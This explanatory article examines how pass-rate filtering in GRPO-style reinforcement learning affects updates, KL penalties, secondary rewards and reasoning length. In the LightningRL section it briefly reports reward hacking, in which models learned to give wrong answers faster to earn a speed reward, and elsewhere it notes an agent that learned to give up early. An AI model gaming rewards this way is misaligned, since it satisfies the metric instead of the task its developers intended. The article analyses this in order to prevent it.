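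Even those gains call for caution because the reported results are inconsistent. The results by level add up to 61.6 percent for the band from 0.3 to 0.7, but the main results table lists 64.6 percent for the same band and benchmark. That discrepancy amounts to 15 problems, far more than the two-problem difference on the easiest level. A model may plausibly lose some skill on easy problems if it rarely trains on them, but a difference of two problems is too small to establish that.

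A narrow band also requires more sampling. With 16 rollouts, the band from 0.4 to 0.6 accepts only groups with 7, 8 or 9 successes. Even if a prompt has the ideal true pass rate of 0.5, this band accepts only 55 percent of its groups, while the band from 0.3 to 0.7 accepts 92 percent. In the experiment, the narrowest band overtook the best result of unfiltered training in less than half as many updates, but it could take longer overall because filling each batch required so many rollouts.

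Bae and colleagues reduced the waiting time by sampling many prompts in parallel and cancelling the unfinished ones as soon as the batch was full. This could bias the batch towards prompts with short responses, since those finish first.

Filtering during training also changes which problems the model sees over time. The researchers saved the batches from the run with the 0.2 to 0.8 band and had the starting and final models attempt them. Both had lower pass rates on the later batches, although the model in training had a pass rate of around 0.5 throughout. The filter selected harder problems as the model improved, without anyone having to sort the problems by difficulty.

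An offline filter with the same band can't do this. Training with one gave a score of 26.3 percent when the pass rates came from the starting model, the same as training with no filter. The score was 28.4 percent when the pass rates came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a stronger model, compared with 29.8 percent for filtering during training. The stronger model's pass rates may have worked better because they were higher than the starting model's but lower than the final model's, and so closer to those in the middle of training.

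### What other methods keep

*SRPO* (2025), a training recipe from the Chinese company Kuaishou, filters prompts between passes through the data. It drops the prompts that the model solved on every attempt but keeps those that the model never solved, in case it learns to solve them later. However, each never-solved prompt uses a full group of rollouts in the next pass and may again produce no signal.

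Zhang and Stratos train only on hard prompts, where at most half the rollouts succeed, which in their groups of eight means one to four successes. They also permanently remove any prompt on which more than 80 percent of rollouts succeed, because they consider it mastered. A single lucky group is enough for removal, and a prompt with a true pass rate of 0.7 has a 26 percent chance of producing seven or eight successes each time the model tries it.

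The upper pass-rate limit of one half helped only with the paper's own training method, which contrasts the best rollouts in a group with the rest instead of computing advantages. With that method, the limit raised the average score from 58.9 to 63.0 percent. With the recipe from *DAPO*, the average score was 61.5 percent with the limit and 61.8 percent without it. The best pass-rate band therefore depends partly on how the algorithm turns rewards into updates.

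As published, their algorithm would remove a prompt as mastered if all eight rollouts were wrong and got the same reward. The algorithm counts the rollouts that share the highest reward in the group, whether or not they are correct. Their text makes clear that they want hard prompts to be able to return later, so their code may well handle this case differently.

Other methods avoid generating useless groups. Zhao and colleagues train a small language model alongside the main one to predict each prompt's average reward from its text. For the first 100 steps, the small model only learns from the results. After that, the researchers skip prompts that it predicts will have zero variance. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the method scored 39.4 percent and took 530 GPU hours. That score is close to the full *DAPO* recipe's, and the GPU time is about the same as plain GRPO's. With a 7-billion-parameter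 model and the same training data, the gain over GRPO was only 0.3 points.

If the small model wrongly predicts that the main model has no chance of solving a prompt, the mistake is hard to notice because the main model never attempts the prompt and there is no result to correct the prediction. The small model can then improve its prediction for that prompt only by learning from similar ones.

Xu and Ding reduce this risk by drawing unpromising prompts less often instead of excluding them. They keep a running estimate of each prompt's pass rate, v, and draw prompts with a weight of √(v(1 − v)) + 0.05. A prompt with an estimate of 0.5 has a weight of 0.55, and one with an estimate of 0 or 1 has a weight of 0.05, so the model sees the second prompt one-eleventh as often. The model attempts a prompt only once each time it is drawn, and the running estimate replaces the group average in the advantage.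 Their method had almost the same average accuracy as GRPO, at 56.0 against 55.7 percent, but did better when the researchers took the most common of 32 answers, at 63.8 against 60.4 percent. They changed several things at once, so these results don't measure the effect of the weights alone.

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Train Less, Learn More*, return to the same prompt instead of drawing a new one. Their method, AERO, first samples eight rollouts per prompt. If all eight fail, the model gets two more attempts at a time until one succeeds or the batch runs out of its shared budget. This is much closer to the process that Xu and Ding's formula describes than dynamic sampling is. For prompts with a few successes, the developers keep every success and only some of the failures. (They also extract a signal from groups that remain all wrong or all correct, by replacing the group average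 with an estimate that is never exactly 0 or 1.)

AERO used about 48 percent less compute than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 47 percent less with a 7-billion-parameter one, and scored similarly or slightly better. Much of the reduction came from updating the model on fewer rollouts per prompt, about 4.6 on average, while GRPO used all 16. The result therefore doesn't show that retrying a hard prompt takes less compute than dropping it and drawing another, as plain filtering does.

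The methods differ most in how they treat prompts that the model never solves:

| Method | No successes | Some successes | Only successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DAPO* | Discard the group; the prompt can return | Keep | Discard the group; the prompt can return |
| Bae and colleagues, 0.3 to 0.7 | Discard the group; the prompt can return | Keep 5 to 11 successes in 16 | Discard the group; the prompt can return |
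| *SRPO* | Keep for the next pass | Keep | Drop |
| Zhang and Stratos | Skip for now (as intended) | Keep 1 to 4 successes in 8; remove the prompt at 7 | Remove for good |
| Zhao and colleagues | Skip before sampling, if predicted | Sample and train | Skip before sampling, if predicted |
| Xu and Ding | Draw rarely | Draw most often near 0.5 | Draw rarely |
| Zhang and colleagues | Try again until a success or the end of the budget | Keep the successes and some or all failures | Keep a few rollouts |

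Zhang and colleagues justify their focus on never-solved prompts by comparing a stronger and a weaker version of GRPO at several points in training. The version with more all-wrong groups tended to have the lower test score, with a correlation of −0.86. However, a weaker model fails more problems, so the correlation would probably appear even if all-wrong groups did not harm training. A better test would be to train two copies of the same model with the same compute, retrying failed prompts for one and drawing new prompts for the other, and compare their scores on hard problems.

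## What filtering changes in the update and what it leaves alone

In the simplest setting for dynamic sampling, which uses plain GRPO and rewards only correctness, the model learns nothing from problems it can't solve, so filtering them out removes no training signal. In several other common settings, those problems do provide a signal, and filtering them out can change what the model does on such problems.

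### What stays the same

GRPO's objective multiplies each rollout's advantage by the ratio of the response's probability under the current parameters to its probability under the parameters that generated it. *ExTra* (2026) includes a short proof that a group with equal rewards contributes nothing whatever these ratios are, because its advantages are all zero. Developers often make several updates from one batch of rollouts, and the ratios move away from 1 after the first update, but such a group still has no effect on the later updates.

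A zero-variance group still counts in the average. Suppose a batch has 512 groups and 60 percent of them have zero variance. The gradient is the sum over the other 205 or so groups, divided by 512. If developers drop the zero-variance groups without replacing them, they divide by about 205 instead, and the gradient points in the same direction but is 2.5 times as large. An optimizer such as AdamW, which *DAPO* uses, mostly removes this difference because it divides each step by a running estimate of recent gradient sizes.

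Some recipes divide advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of the group's own. Zero-variance groups add zeros to that calculation, which lowers the standard deviation. In the same example, dropping them first would reduce every remaining advantage to about 63 percent of its previous size. Because this factor is also the same for every advantage, the direction of the update doesn't change.

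Refilling the batch has a larger effect. Training on every group sampled to fill the batch, about 1,280 in this example, would give the same update apart from its scale. Dynamic sampling is therefore equivalent to a larger batch whose size is adjusted at each step. It doesn't favor one kind of useful problem over another, because the replacements come from the same training set in the same proportions.

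The difference in batch size can be large. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) reports the share of rollouts that a zero-variance filter would keep in the first 200 steps of training three Qwen3 base models, with 256 groups of eight rollouts per step. The share was about 34 percent, or 87 groups, for the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) and between 44 and 49 percent for the two larger ones. An average over 87 groups has about 1.7 times as much sampling noise as an average over 256.

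Less noise could speed up training, improve the final model, or both. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to separate these effects in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They found that the order of the training data and the method of normalizing advantages mainly changed how quickly a model approached its performance ceiling, while batch size could change the ceiling itself. So under the equivalence argument, dynamic sampling could still improve the final score, but developers could probably get the same benefit by sampling more prompts.

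All of this assumes that developers drop only zero-variance groups, keep the prompts in the training set, include no term besides the reward in the objective, use the group mean as the baseline, and reward only correctness. Each assumption fails in some published recipe.

### Dropping groups that would have taught the model something

Zhang and Stratos's upper limit of one half also removes groups with five, six or seven successes in eight, whose advantages aren't zero. In a group with five successes, the absolute values of the advantages add up to 7.7, almost as much as in an evenly split group, and each of the three failures would have received an advantage of −1.29. The limit therefore changes what the model learns by giving it fewer corrections on problems that it usually solves.

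Permanently removing prompts also changes the training set. ScaleRL, the recipe that Khatri and colleagues recommend, drops zero-variance groups and permanently removes prompts once their pass rate reaches 0.9. A prompt with a true pass rate of 0.95 would still produce at least one failure in 56 percent of groups of 16, so removing it loses those updates. The model also can't train on the problem again if it later gets worse at it.

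At the hard end, the cost depends on how many prompts become solvable during training. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, measured the share of prompts on which a model earned no reward, before and after one pass of GRPO training:

| Model and problem set | Before (percent) | After (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, MATH | 45.6 | 39.9 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, DAPO-MATH | 82.9 | 78.2 |
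| 7 billion parameters, MATH | 41.7 | 39.3 |
| 7 billion parameters, DAPO-MATH | 79.2 | 77.5 |

For the smaller model on MATH, the drop of 5.7 points represents an eighth of the prompts that earned no reward at first. For the larger model on DAPO-MATH, the drop represents about one in fifty of those prompts. These are net figures, so more prompts may have become solvable while others became unsolvable. The training run was also short, at only one pass. Still, an offline filter would have removed all the prompts that earned no reward at first before training began.

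### The pull toward the starting model

Many versions of GRPO include a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty depends on the sampled responses but not on their rewards, so it applies to a group of eight failures as much as to any other group. It has no effect at the first update, when the policy and the starting model are identical, but after that it pulls the policy back toward the starting model.

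Zero-variance groups increase the weight of the KL term relative to the rewards. If 34 percent of groups have mixed rewards, the rewards act on about a third of the batch, while the KL term acts on all of it. If the KL term's pull is about equally strong on every problem, its relative weight is then about three times what it would be in a batch of only mixed-reward groups. He and colleagues give this as their reason for training only on groups with non-zero advantages. They warn that the extra weight could make training unstable, and that the same applies to an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its token probabilities spread out.

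On a problem that the model never solves, the KL term may be the only part of the loss that still updates the model. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that it could then make the model unlearn on hard problems. Whether this would be bad depends on what the model unlearns. Suppose that training on solvable problems has made a model more likely to continue until the token limit, even on problems it cannot solve. A KL term on those unsolvable problems would pull the model back toward its original behavior there, and a filter that drops all-wrong groups would remove that pull. This effect is inferred from the form of the penalty rather than measured.

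*IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared training with and without the KL term and the entropy bonus. The easy set had about 6,000 problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved in 30 to 60 percent of attempts, and the hard set had about 5,000 that it solved at most once in 16 attempts. Using both terms gave the best results on the easy set but made training unstable on the hard set, where the model did better without them.

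The researchers also tried applying the two terms only to groups with mixed rewards. This reduced the instability on the hard set, but removing the terms gave higher rewards. Zero-variance groups were therefore part of the problem but probably not all of it. The final recipe for hard problems has neither term and no zero-variance filter. This fits the equivalence argument, because without the two terms the filter changes little except the batch size.

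Other developers leave out the KL term for their own reasons. *DAPO* drops it because a model that learns long reasoning has to move far from its starting point. According to He and colleagues, the term held back performance late in training. Khatri and colleagues also start from a version of GRPO without the term, in line with other large training runs.

Some developers who use a KL penalty subtract it from each rollout's reward before computing the advantages. Eight wrong answers then get different rewards, because some diverge further from the starting model than others. *ARES* (2025) argues against this on the grounds that it adds a signal unrelated to the task to the comparison within the group and makes the advantages noisier. A penalty applied as a separate term doesn't affect that comparison.

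Dividing by the standard deviation makes the effect worse. If four wrong answers have penalties of 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 and 0.004, their advantages are about +1.3, +0.4, −0.4 and −1.3, the same as if the penalties were a thousand times larger. For problems that the model sometimes solves, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that the division weights the KL pull by 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the pass rate. As an unintended result, the pull is about 3.6 times as strong at a pass rate of 0.02 as at 0.5.

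### Baselines from outside the group

Xu and Ding replace the group average with a running estimate, which, like PPO's value model, can give failures a negative advantage even when every attempt fails. These advantages shrink toward zero as repeated failures lower the estimate, but a filter that discarded these failures would still remove a useful signal.

Even when the advantage is non-zero, updates on a hopeless problem add noise but, to a first approximation, don't make a behavior more or less likely on average. Suppose that 80 percent of responses to such a problem show a certain behavior, all responses get a reward of 0, and the estimate is still above 0. Each update then makes the sampled response less likely. Updating on a response with the behavior lowers the behavior's log-odds (a measure of its probability) by 0.2 units, and updating on one without it raises them by 0.8 units. The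 first case happens 80 percent of the time and the second 20 percent, so the two effects cancel out on average.

### Which behaviors the rewards select

For problems that do produce mixed rewards, a simple formula gives the direction in which GRPO pushes a behavior. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, derive it while studying when training teaches a model to bluff. Suppose that a share h of the model's responses to one problem show some behavior, such as trying again after a failed first attempt. In a group of n rollouts, add up the advantages of those that show it. A positive total is a push toward the behavior, and a negative total is a push away from it. If the advantage is the reward minus the group's mean, the total is on average:

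expected push = (n − 1) × h(1 − h) × (mean reward with the behavior − mean reward without it)

The derivation takes three steps:

1. Take one rollout that shows the behavior. Its own reward is part of the group mean, so its advantage is (n − 1)/n times the gap between its reward and the average reward of the other rollouts.
2. A share h of those others also show the behavior, and only the remaining 1 − h differ. The expected gap is therefore 1 − h times the difference in mean reward.
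3. A group contains nh rollouts with the behavior on average. Multiplying nh by the expected advantage of each gives the formula.

For example, suppose a model persists in 80 percent of its responses to a problem and then succeeds 37.5 percent of the time. In the other 20 percent, it gives up early and never succeeds. With groups of eight, the expected push toward persisting is 7 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.375 = 0.42. If no response succeeds, the difference in mean reward is 0, so the push is also 0.

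The push is also 0 if persisting and giving up succeed equally often. Correctness rewards don't penalize wasted tokens, so they neither reinforce nor discourage persistence that doesn't change the success rate. If a quick guess succeeded more often than continued work, the push toward persisting would be negative. As the model comes to persist nearly every time, h(1 − h) approaches 0 and the push fades, because hardly any other responses are left for comparison.

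The 0.42 figure is an average over all groups, including the 6 percent in which all eight rollouts fail or, very rarely, all succeed. Dropping those groups raises the average to 0.45. This is the same change of scale as before, and it doesn't alter the sign of the push or the behavior it favors.

Standard GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which raises the expected push in the example from 0.42 to about 0.94. With rewards of only 0 and 1, this division cannot reverse the push on a single problem, because the update from every mixed group still reinforces whatever is more common among its successes than among its failures. The division changes how much each problem counts, however, and with more than two reward values it can shift the balance between behaviors, as Bottman and Oblomkov calculate for their rewards.

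Bottman and Oblomkov prove the formula only for a model that chooses between two verdicts at the start of its response. The arithmetic of the advantages holds for any feature that a response either has or lacks, but persistence develops over thousands of tokens, so the same total advantage may change it more or less than it would change a one-word verdict. GRPO also reinforces features that don't cause success, such as a phrase that happens to appear more often in successful responses.

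### A length penalty on wrong answers

So far, all wrong answers to a problem were assumed to get the same reward. Many recipes also reward other things, such as correct formatting in the experiments by Bae and colleagues, so two wrong answers can get different rewards.

*DAPO* adds a length penalty. Responses of up to 16,384 tokens have no penalty. Over the next 4,096 tokens the penalty grows steadily from 0 to −1, which it reaches at the limit of 20,480. A correct answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1, and the penalty comes on top. Suppose that a group consists of four wrong answers:

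| Length (tokens) | Correctness reward | Length penalty | Total reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | −1 | 0 | −1 | +0.9 |
| 15,000 | −1 | 0 | −1 | +0.9 |
| 18,432 | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.3 |
| 20,480 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1.5 |

The two shorter answers are as wrong as the others, but GRPO would reinforce every token in them. On a problem it can't solve, the model would learn to give shorter wrong answers. The formula for the expected push gives the same result, since the mean reward is −1 for stopping within 16,384 tokens and −1.75 for continuing past that point.

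With *DAPO*'s full recipe this doesn't happen, because its filter counts correct answers instead of comparing total rewards. It drops any group with no correct answers, even if the total rewards differ. The rule that He and colleagues use keeps every group with at least one non-zero advantage, which has the same effect in their work because they reward only correctness. With a length penalty, their rule would keep the group shown in the table. Developers who implement "dynamic sampling" could therefore get different behavior on hard problems depending on which rule they use.

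*DAPO* added dynamic sampling to a recipe that already included the length penalty, and the score rose 8 points. Dynamic sampling supplied more useful groups, but it also removed the penalty's pressure toward short failures in all-wrong groups and toward short successes in all-correct groups. The ablation can't show how much each of these effects contributed to the gain.

The filter doesn't remove the pressure toward shorter responses on problems that the model almost never solves. Suppose a group of 16 rollouts contains one correct answer and one wrong answer, both under 16,384 tokens, and the other 14 reach the limit without an answer. The total rewards are 1, −1 and fourteen times −2. The group passes the filter because it has one success. The correct answer gets an advantage of about +3.7, the short wrong answer gets +1.0, and each of the long failures gets −0.3. GRPO therefore reinforces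 the wrong answer because most of the other rollouts were longer.

### A speed reward on wrong answers

Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026) encountered a similar problem with a different reward in *LightningRL*. They trained diffusion language models, which can produce several tokens at once, to answer faster without making more mistakes. The reward combined correctness with the average number of tokens per step. When every response in a group was wrong, speed dominated the total reward, so a model could score higher by producing wrong answers faster. The researchers report that this often led to reward hacking.

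The speed reward has an especially strong effect in all-wrong groups because the method normalizes correctness and speed separately within each group and then adds the results. In an all-wrong group, the correctness part is zero for every response, but the speed part is as large as in any other group, even if the responses differ only slightly in speed.

Hu and colleagues keep a group only if it has at least one correct response and a minimum spread in speed. *DAPO* drops groups in which every response is correct, but they keep these groups because the speed reward then favors the fastest correct answer, as intended. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, training without this filter was slower, levelled off at a lower reward and eventually collapsed. Training with the filter remained stable. The comparison tests both requirements at once, so it doesn't show how much of the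 improvement came from dropping all-wrong groups.

In both recipes the filter does more than save compute, since it stops a secondary reward from deciding how the model fails.

### Behavior on hopeless problems

Under GRPO, problems the model never solves cause no systematic change to it if developers drop every all-wrong group, or if they reward only correctness and use neither a KL term nor an entropy bonus. The model's behavior on these problems, such as working until the token limit, giving up or guessing, must then come from earlier training or from updates on other problems.

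Bottman and Oblomkov give a formula for the second source. To a first approximation, one training step changes the log-odds of a behavior on any problem, in the batch or not, by the sum of the pushes from all the problems in the batch, each multiplied by a measure of how similar the two problems are. Each problem has a direction in which changing the model's parameters would most increase the behavior on that problem. A push on one problem carries over to another if their directions are nearly the same, and doesn't carry over at all if they are at right angles.

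In the earlier example, a solvable problem gave a push of 0.42 toward persisting. An unsolvable problem gives no push, but if similar parameter changes increase persistence on both problems, the model will also persist more on the unsolvable one. This similarity seems likely for mathematics problems, because a model often can't tell at the start which ones it will solve, and it uses the same parameters to decide whether to continue.

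Bottman and Oblomkov found some direct evidence of such overlap when they asked two small coding models to judge whether programs were correct. In one model's measured gradients, updates on correct programs moved the verdict on buggy programs 0.89 times as far as updates on other buggy programs did. In the other model, the ratio was 0.99. But the models chose between the same two verdicts, in the same format, for both kinds of program, which makes a large overlap likely. Bottman and Oblomkov also cite work in which updates for different tasks were nearly at right angles.

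Most of the changes that reasoning training makes to a model's behavior on problems it cannot solve probably carry over from problems it can sometimes solve. This is still an inference from the mathematics and from measurements of a one-word verdict. Where the overlap between the two kinds of problems is small, the model would largely keep the habits it had before training.

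## Effects on the length of reasoning

The choice of training problems could affect how long a model reasons on all other problems, if habits carry over from training. Bounhar and colleagues claim that it does, and that filtering is one cause of needlessly long answers. In their account, a filter that drops easy problems leaves the ones with long solutions, so the model earns its rewards mostly with long responses. It learns to associate length with reward and writes at length even on problems with short solutions.

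*ChainPrune* (2026) provides good evidence for the first step. It compared the shortest correct responses at different levels of difficulty and found that they were longer for harder problems.

The second step, that training on hard problems makes responses longer, is less certain. GRPO compares responses only with others to the same problem, so it doesn't compare a correct 12,000-token response to a hard problem with a 1,000-token response to an easy one. Training on hard problems therefore makes responses longer only if longer attempts at the same problem succeed more often than shorter ones, or if the training formula favors length.

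Bounhar and colleagues also argue from information theory that, on average, each extra token can only reduce uncertainty about the model's final answer. This is true, but a short response also ends with a definite answer, and a model can be certain of a wrong answer. Because the reward depends on correctness, the argument doesn't explain why training would favor longer responses.

### Training with the easier problems kept

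To test their claim, Bounhar and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 using GRPO, with 128 problems per step, 16 responses per problem and a limit of 16,384 tokens. The reward had no length penalty. The first stage ran for 1,050 steps on a set with a deliberately large share of moderately easy problems. The second ran for 255 steps and made two passes through about 14,500 problems from DeepMath-103K, a collection with difficulty ratings. It moved from easier problems to harder ones.

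They tested the model before training and after each stage, with a limit of 42,000 tokens:

| Benchmark | Score before (percent) | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | Tokens before | After stage 1 | After stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 73.3 | 60.0 | 70.0 | 21,090 | 10,604 | 9,368 |
| Omni-MATH-Hard (olympiad problems) | 4.6 | 35.8 | 47.4 | 29,642 | 12,380 | 11,612 |
| MATH-500 | 97.6 | 95.0 | 95.2 | 5,466 | 3,575 | 3,162 |
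| GSM-Plus (altered grade-school problems) | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.0 | 1,792 | 2,124 | 1,893 |
| GPQA Diamond (expert science questions) | 67.2 | 63.6 | 70.2 | 8,882 | 6,926 | 6,290 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 38.6 | 39.9 | 39.5 | 2,074 | 2,013 | 1,950 |
| Average | 61.7 | 63.9 | 68.6 | 11,491 | 6,270 | 5,712 |

Responses became half as long, and the average score rose by 6.8 points. That rise comes entirely from Omni-MATH-Hard, since the average over the other five benchmarks fell from 73.1 to 72.8. The starting model's score of 4.6 percent on Omni-MATH-Hard is suspiciously low, because two other small models in the comparison scored 32 and 35 percent there despite doing far worse on AIME. The starting model's responses averaged almost 30,000 tokens, so many may have reached the length limit before giving an answer.

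On AIME, the final model solved 21 of 30 problems, one fewer than before training, using less than half the tokens. After the first stage, which had the most easy problems, the model solved only 18.

### Easy problems or the token limit

Bounhar and colleagues don't report a run that keeps the 16,384-token limit but leaves out the easy problems. They compare their models only with the starting model and three other released models, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the easy problems from that of the limit.

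The token limit alone could have shortened the responses. At the start of training, more than 15 percent of them reached it, which usually means a reward of 0. Suppose that 15 percent of the responses to a problem reach the limit and the rest succeed 60 percent of the time. In groups of 16, the formula for the expected push gives 15 × 0.15 × 0.85 × (0 − 0.6), or about −1.1, a push away from reaching the limit. This push comes from problems where some responses finish correctly and others reach the limit. An ordinary pass-rate filter keeps those problems and drops the ones that are always solved, which Bounhar and colleagues also dropped.

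Response length fell most on the benchmarks where the starting model's responses were longest, by 61 percent on Omni-MATH-Hard and 56 percent on AIME. On GSM-Plus, the easiest of the mathematics benchmarks, it rose by 19 percent after the first stage and ended 6 percent above its starting value. A token limit would produce this pattern. If training on easy problems had taught the model to be brief, its responses to easy problems should also have become shorter, unless there was little left to cut.

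The second stage's results also suggest that the easy problems were not the main cause of the shorter responses. For each area of mathematics, the researchers kept only the lowest difficulty level at which the model solved less than 75 percent of a sample, and all levels above it. If easy problems were the main cause, training on this harder set should have made responses longer again. Instead, responses became shorter on all six benchmarks, by 9 percent on average. The first stage's effect could have lasted through 255 more steps, but the limit, which stayed the same, is a simpler explanation.

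Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Length Shift*, come close to providing the missing control. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with an 8,000-token limit. One version dropped every zero-variance group and had no length penalty, but it did have a KL penalty on selected tokens. Its responses on AIME 2024 fell from 15,498 to 6,879 tokens, while accuracy rose from 30.0 to 51.5 percent. Responses can therefore shrink by more than half even when always-solved problems don't contribute to the updates. The training set still contained moderately easy problems, so the comparison doesn't rule out an effect from those.

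Wu and colleagues also varied the token limit on the same data. Their full method cuts off unusually long responses to always-solved problems. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, it produced responses of 5,151 tokens and 52.2 percent accuracy on AIME 2024. With a limit of 4,000, the figures were 3,342 tokens and 43.1 percent.

Easy problems may still shorten responses in another way. The version of GRPO that Bounhar and colleagues use divides each response's contribution by its length, so a token in a 2,000-token response counts four times as much as one in an 8,000-token response. Short responses therefore get stronger reinforcement per token than long ones when they are correct, and a stronger penalty per token when they are wrong. This would favor brevity on easy problems, which the model usually solves, and length on hard problems, which it usually fails, much as Bounhar and colleagues claim.

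Response length depends on the training formula as well as the problems. When Wu and colleagues gave every token equal weight, as *DAPO* does, responses on AIME 2024 grew from 5,151 to 6,334 tokens. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a larger difference from correcting the length bias in a relative of GRPO. Responses from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct on a validation set averaged 11,014 tokens with the correction and 6,757 without it. Developers who change the filter and the formula together can't tell which one changed the length.

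### A search agent that learned to stop sooner

A large drop in length can also follow the usual filter. *KARL* (2026) describes a search agent that Databricks trained from GLM 4.5 Air. In one of its two training tasks, BrowseComp-Plus, the agent must find a single person, work or other entity that meets several conditions. The evidence is spread across a collection of about 100,000 documents. The agent can take up to 200 steps, and its only tool is a search that returns up to 20 documents.

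The researchers generated new questions of this kind and had the agent attempt each one eight times. They dropped the questions that it always or never answered correctly, and then used another model to remove ambiguous questions and wrong reference answers. This left 1,218 questions for the first round of training.

In the data for that round, the median attempt took 50 steps, and many attempts ran to the 200-step cap. The trained agent produced the data for the second round, where the median was 20 steps and attempts no longer clustered at the cap. However, the second round also used new questions, so the drop in the median may not be due only to the change in the agent.

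A better comparison is between attempts at the same questions before and after training, using a version of the agent trained only on this task. Attempts became shorter whether the original model had solved a question never, sometimes or always. The drop was largest on the always-solved questions, from an average of 51.1 steps to 36.3. The filter had removed those questions from training, so the agent must have learned from other questions to stop sooner.

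Many of the steps saved were unnecessary. The researchers examined 87 questions for which the original model and the agents from both rounds of training had all found every required document. In attempts that ended in a wrong answer, the original model made an average of 134 more searches after finding the last document it needed. After two rounds of training, the average fell to about 57. Accuracy on the 87 questions rose from 53 to 71 percent. However, some of the shortening came from giving up early, since the share of attempts that the researchers classified this way also rose.

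In contrast, Wu and colleagues found that responses to mathematics problems their model already solved on every attempt grew longer during GRPO training without a KL penalty. This happened on both training and test problems. Words that signal doubt or checking, such as "wait" and "however", became more common on easy and hard problems, with a larger increase on the hard ones. They conclude that habits from hard problems carry over to easy ones. This is the best direct evidence for the last step in Bounhar and colleagues' claim, although Wu and colleagues didn't compare this training with a run that had more easy problems.

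Both results are possible because the change carries over from problems that the model sometimes solves, and its direction depends on which attempts at those problems succeed. Suppose a search agent goes past 100 steps in half its attempts at a question, and succeeds in 20 percent of those but 60 percent of the shorter ones. In groups of eight, the expected push toward long searches is 7 × 0.25 × (0.2 − 0.6) = −0.7. Suppose also that a model rechecks its work in half its attempts at a mathematics problem, and succeeds in 60 percent of those but 40 percent of the others. The expected push toward rechecking is +0.35. A filter would keep both problems, since their pass rates are 0.4 and 0.5, but training on the first makes the model more likely to stop early, while training on the second makes it more likely to continue.

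Databricks trained its agent with a different algorithm from GRPO, but one that, like GRPO, compares each attempt with the others at the same question. On the agent's second training task, writing reports from biomedical abstracts, the median attempt grew from 4 steps to 6. More searching probably helped there, because a good report draws on many sources.

### Solvable and unsolvable problems under PPO

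Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the reward itself pushes length up or down. Their main analysis concerns PPO, which gives each token its own advantage. A setting called λ, often 0.95, controls how quickly the influence of the final reward fades for earlier tokens. If λ is below 1 and the value model's predictions change little from token to token, the average loss over a response of T tokens is roughly proportional to:

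−R / (T(1 − λ))

R is the final reward minus the value model's last prediction. With λ at 0.95, a failed response with an R of −0.5 has a loss of 0.01 at 1,000 tokens and 0.001 at 10,000. A successful response with an R of +0.5 has a loss of −0.01 at 1,000 tokens and −0.001 at 10,000. Because training reduces the loss, the researchers conclude that it favors longer responses after failures and shorter ones after successes.

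That conclusion needs another step, because training changes the probabilities of tokens and doesn't adjust T directly. The formula implies that a failure penalizes a short response more than a long one. When every response to a problem fails, equal penalties would cancel out on average, as in the earlier example of a hopeless problem. Because these penalties are unequal, the model instead drifts toward long responses, which are penalized less.

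Fatemi and colleagues tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and four olympiad problems that it never solved. Under PPO, responses grew longer as the loss fell, even though every response got the same reward of −0.5. The growth in length is more informative than its link to the loss, because the loss formula has response length T in the denominator, so a longer response would lower the loss whatever made it longer.

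GRPO with a KL term instead shortened responses to fewer than 80 tokens on four olympiad problems. This is surprising because the KL term pulls the model toward its starting version, which wrote thousands of tokens on hard problems. The researchers suggest that shorter responses incur a smaller KL penalty. Never-solved problems can therefore lengthen responses, shorten them or leave their length unchanged, depending on the algorithm, and filtering out these problems removes any such effect.

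For solvable problems, the researchers used three sets of four AIME problems, with average pass rates of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.16. Responses became shorter as accuracy rose in all three sets, under both PPO and GRPO. So training a model on problems it solves only about one time in six doesn't necessarily make its responses longer. However, because each set had only four problems, the model could also have needed less reasoning because it had learned the answers.

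A further experiment makes that explanation less likely. Fatemi and colleagues trained two models with PPO on only eight problems from the hardest level of MATH, then tested them on three other mathematics benchmarks and a set of science questions. Average response length fell from 6,848 to 3,119 tokens for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 5,249 to 3,149 for the 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy fell by about 1 to 3 points on each mathematics benchmark but rose on the science questions, from 40.6 to 53.1 percent for the smaller model. The researchers chose which versions to test partly for their short responses, so the reductions in length are close to a best case.

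They advise training first on hard problems and then on a small set that the model solves at least occasionally. A filter that drops never-solved problems already provides the second kind of set, which is evidence against the idea that filtering generally causes long answers. The hardest problems that pass the filter may still lengthen answers, since *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) links longer responses after training on hard problems to filler.

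### What to log

The average response length in a training batch is hard to interpret because the filter changes which problems are in the batch. *Dynamics-Predictive Sampling for Active RL Finetuning of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compares several ways of choosing problems from MATH. Average response length rose faster with dynamic sampling than with uniform sampling. Dynamic sampling selects harder problems as the model improves, so the average could rise even if the model answered each problem at the same length as before. Another method removed so many easy problems that a 7-billion-parameter model's average response length rose sharply late in training.

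Developers can avoid this confusion by regularly testing the model on a fixed set of problems that the filter doesn't touch. They should group the problems by the starting model's pass rate, with separate groups for problems it always solves and problems it never solves. Each problem should stay in its original group throughout training. Otherwise, problems that the model learns to solve will move into easier groups and change those groups' averages.

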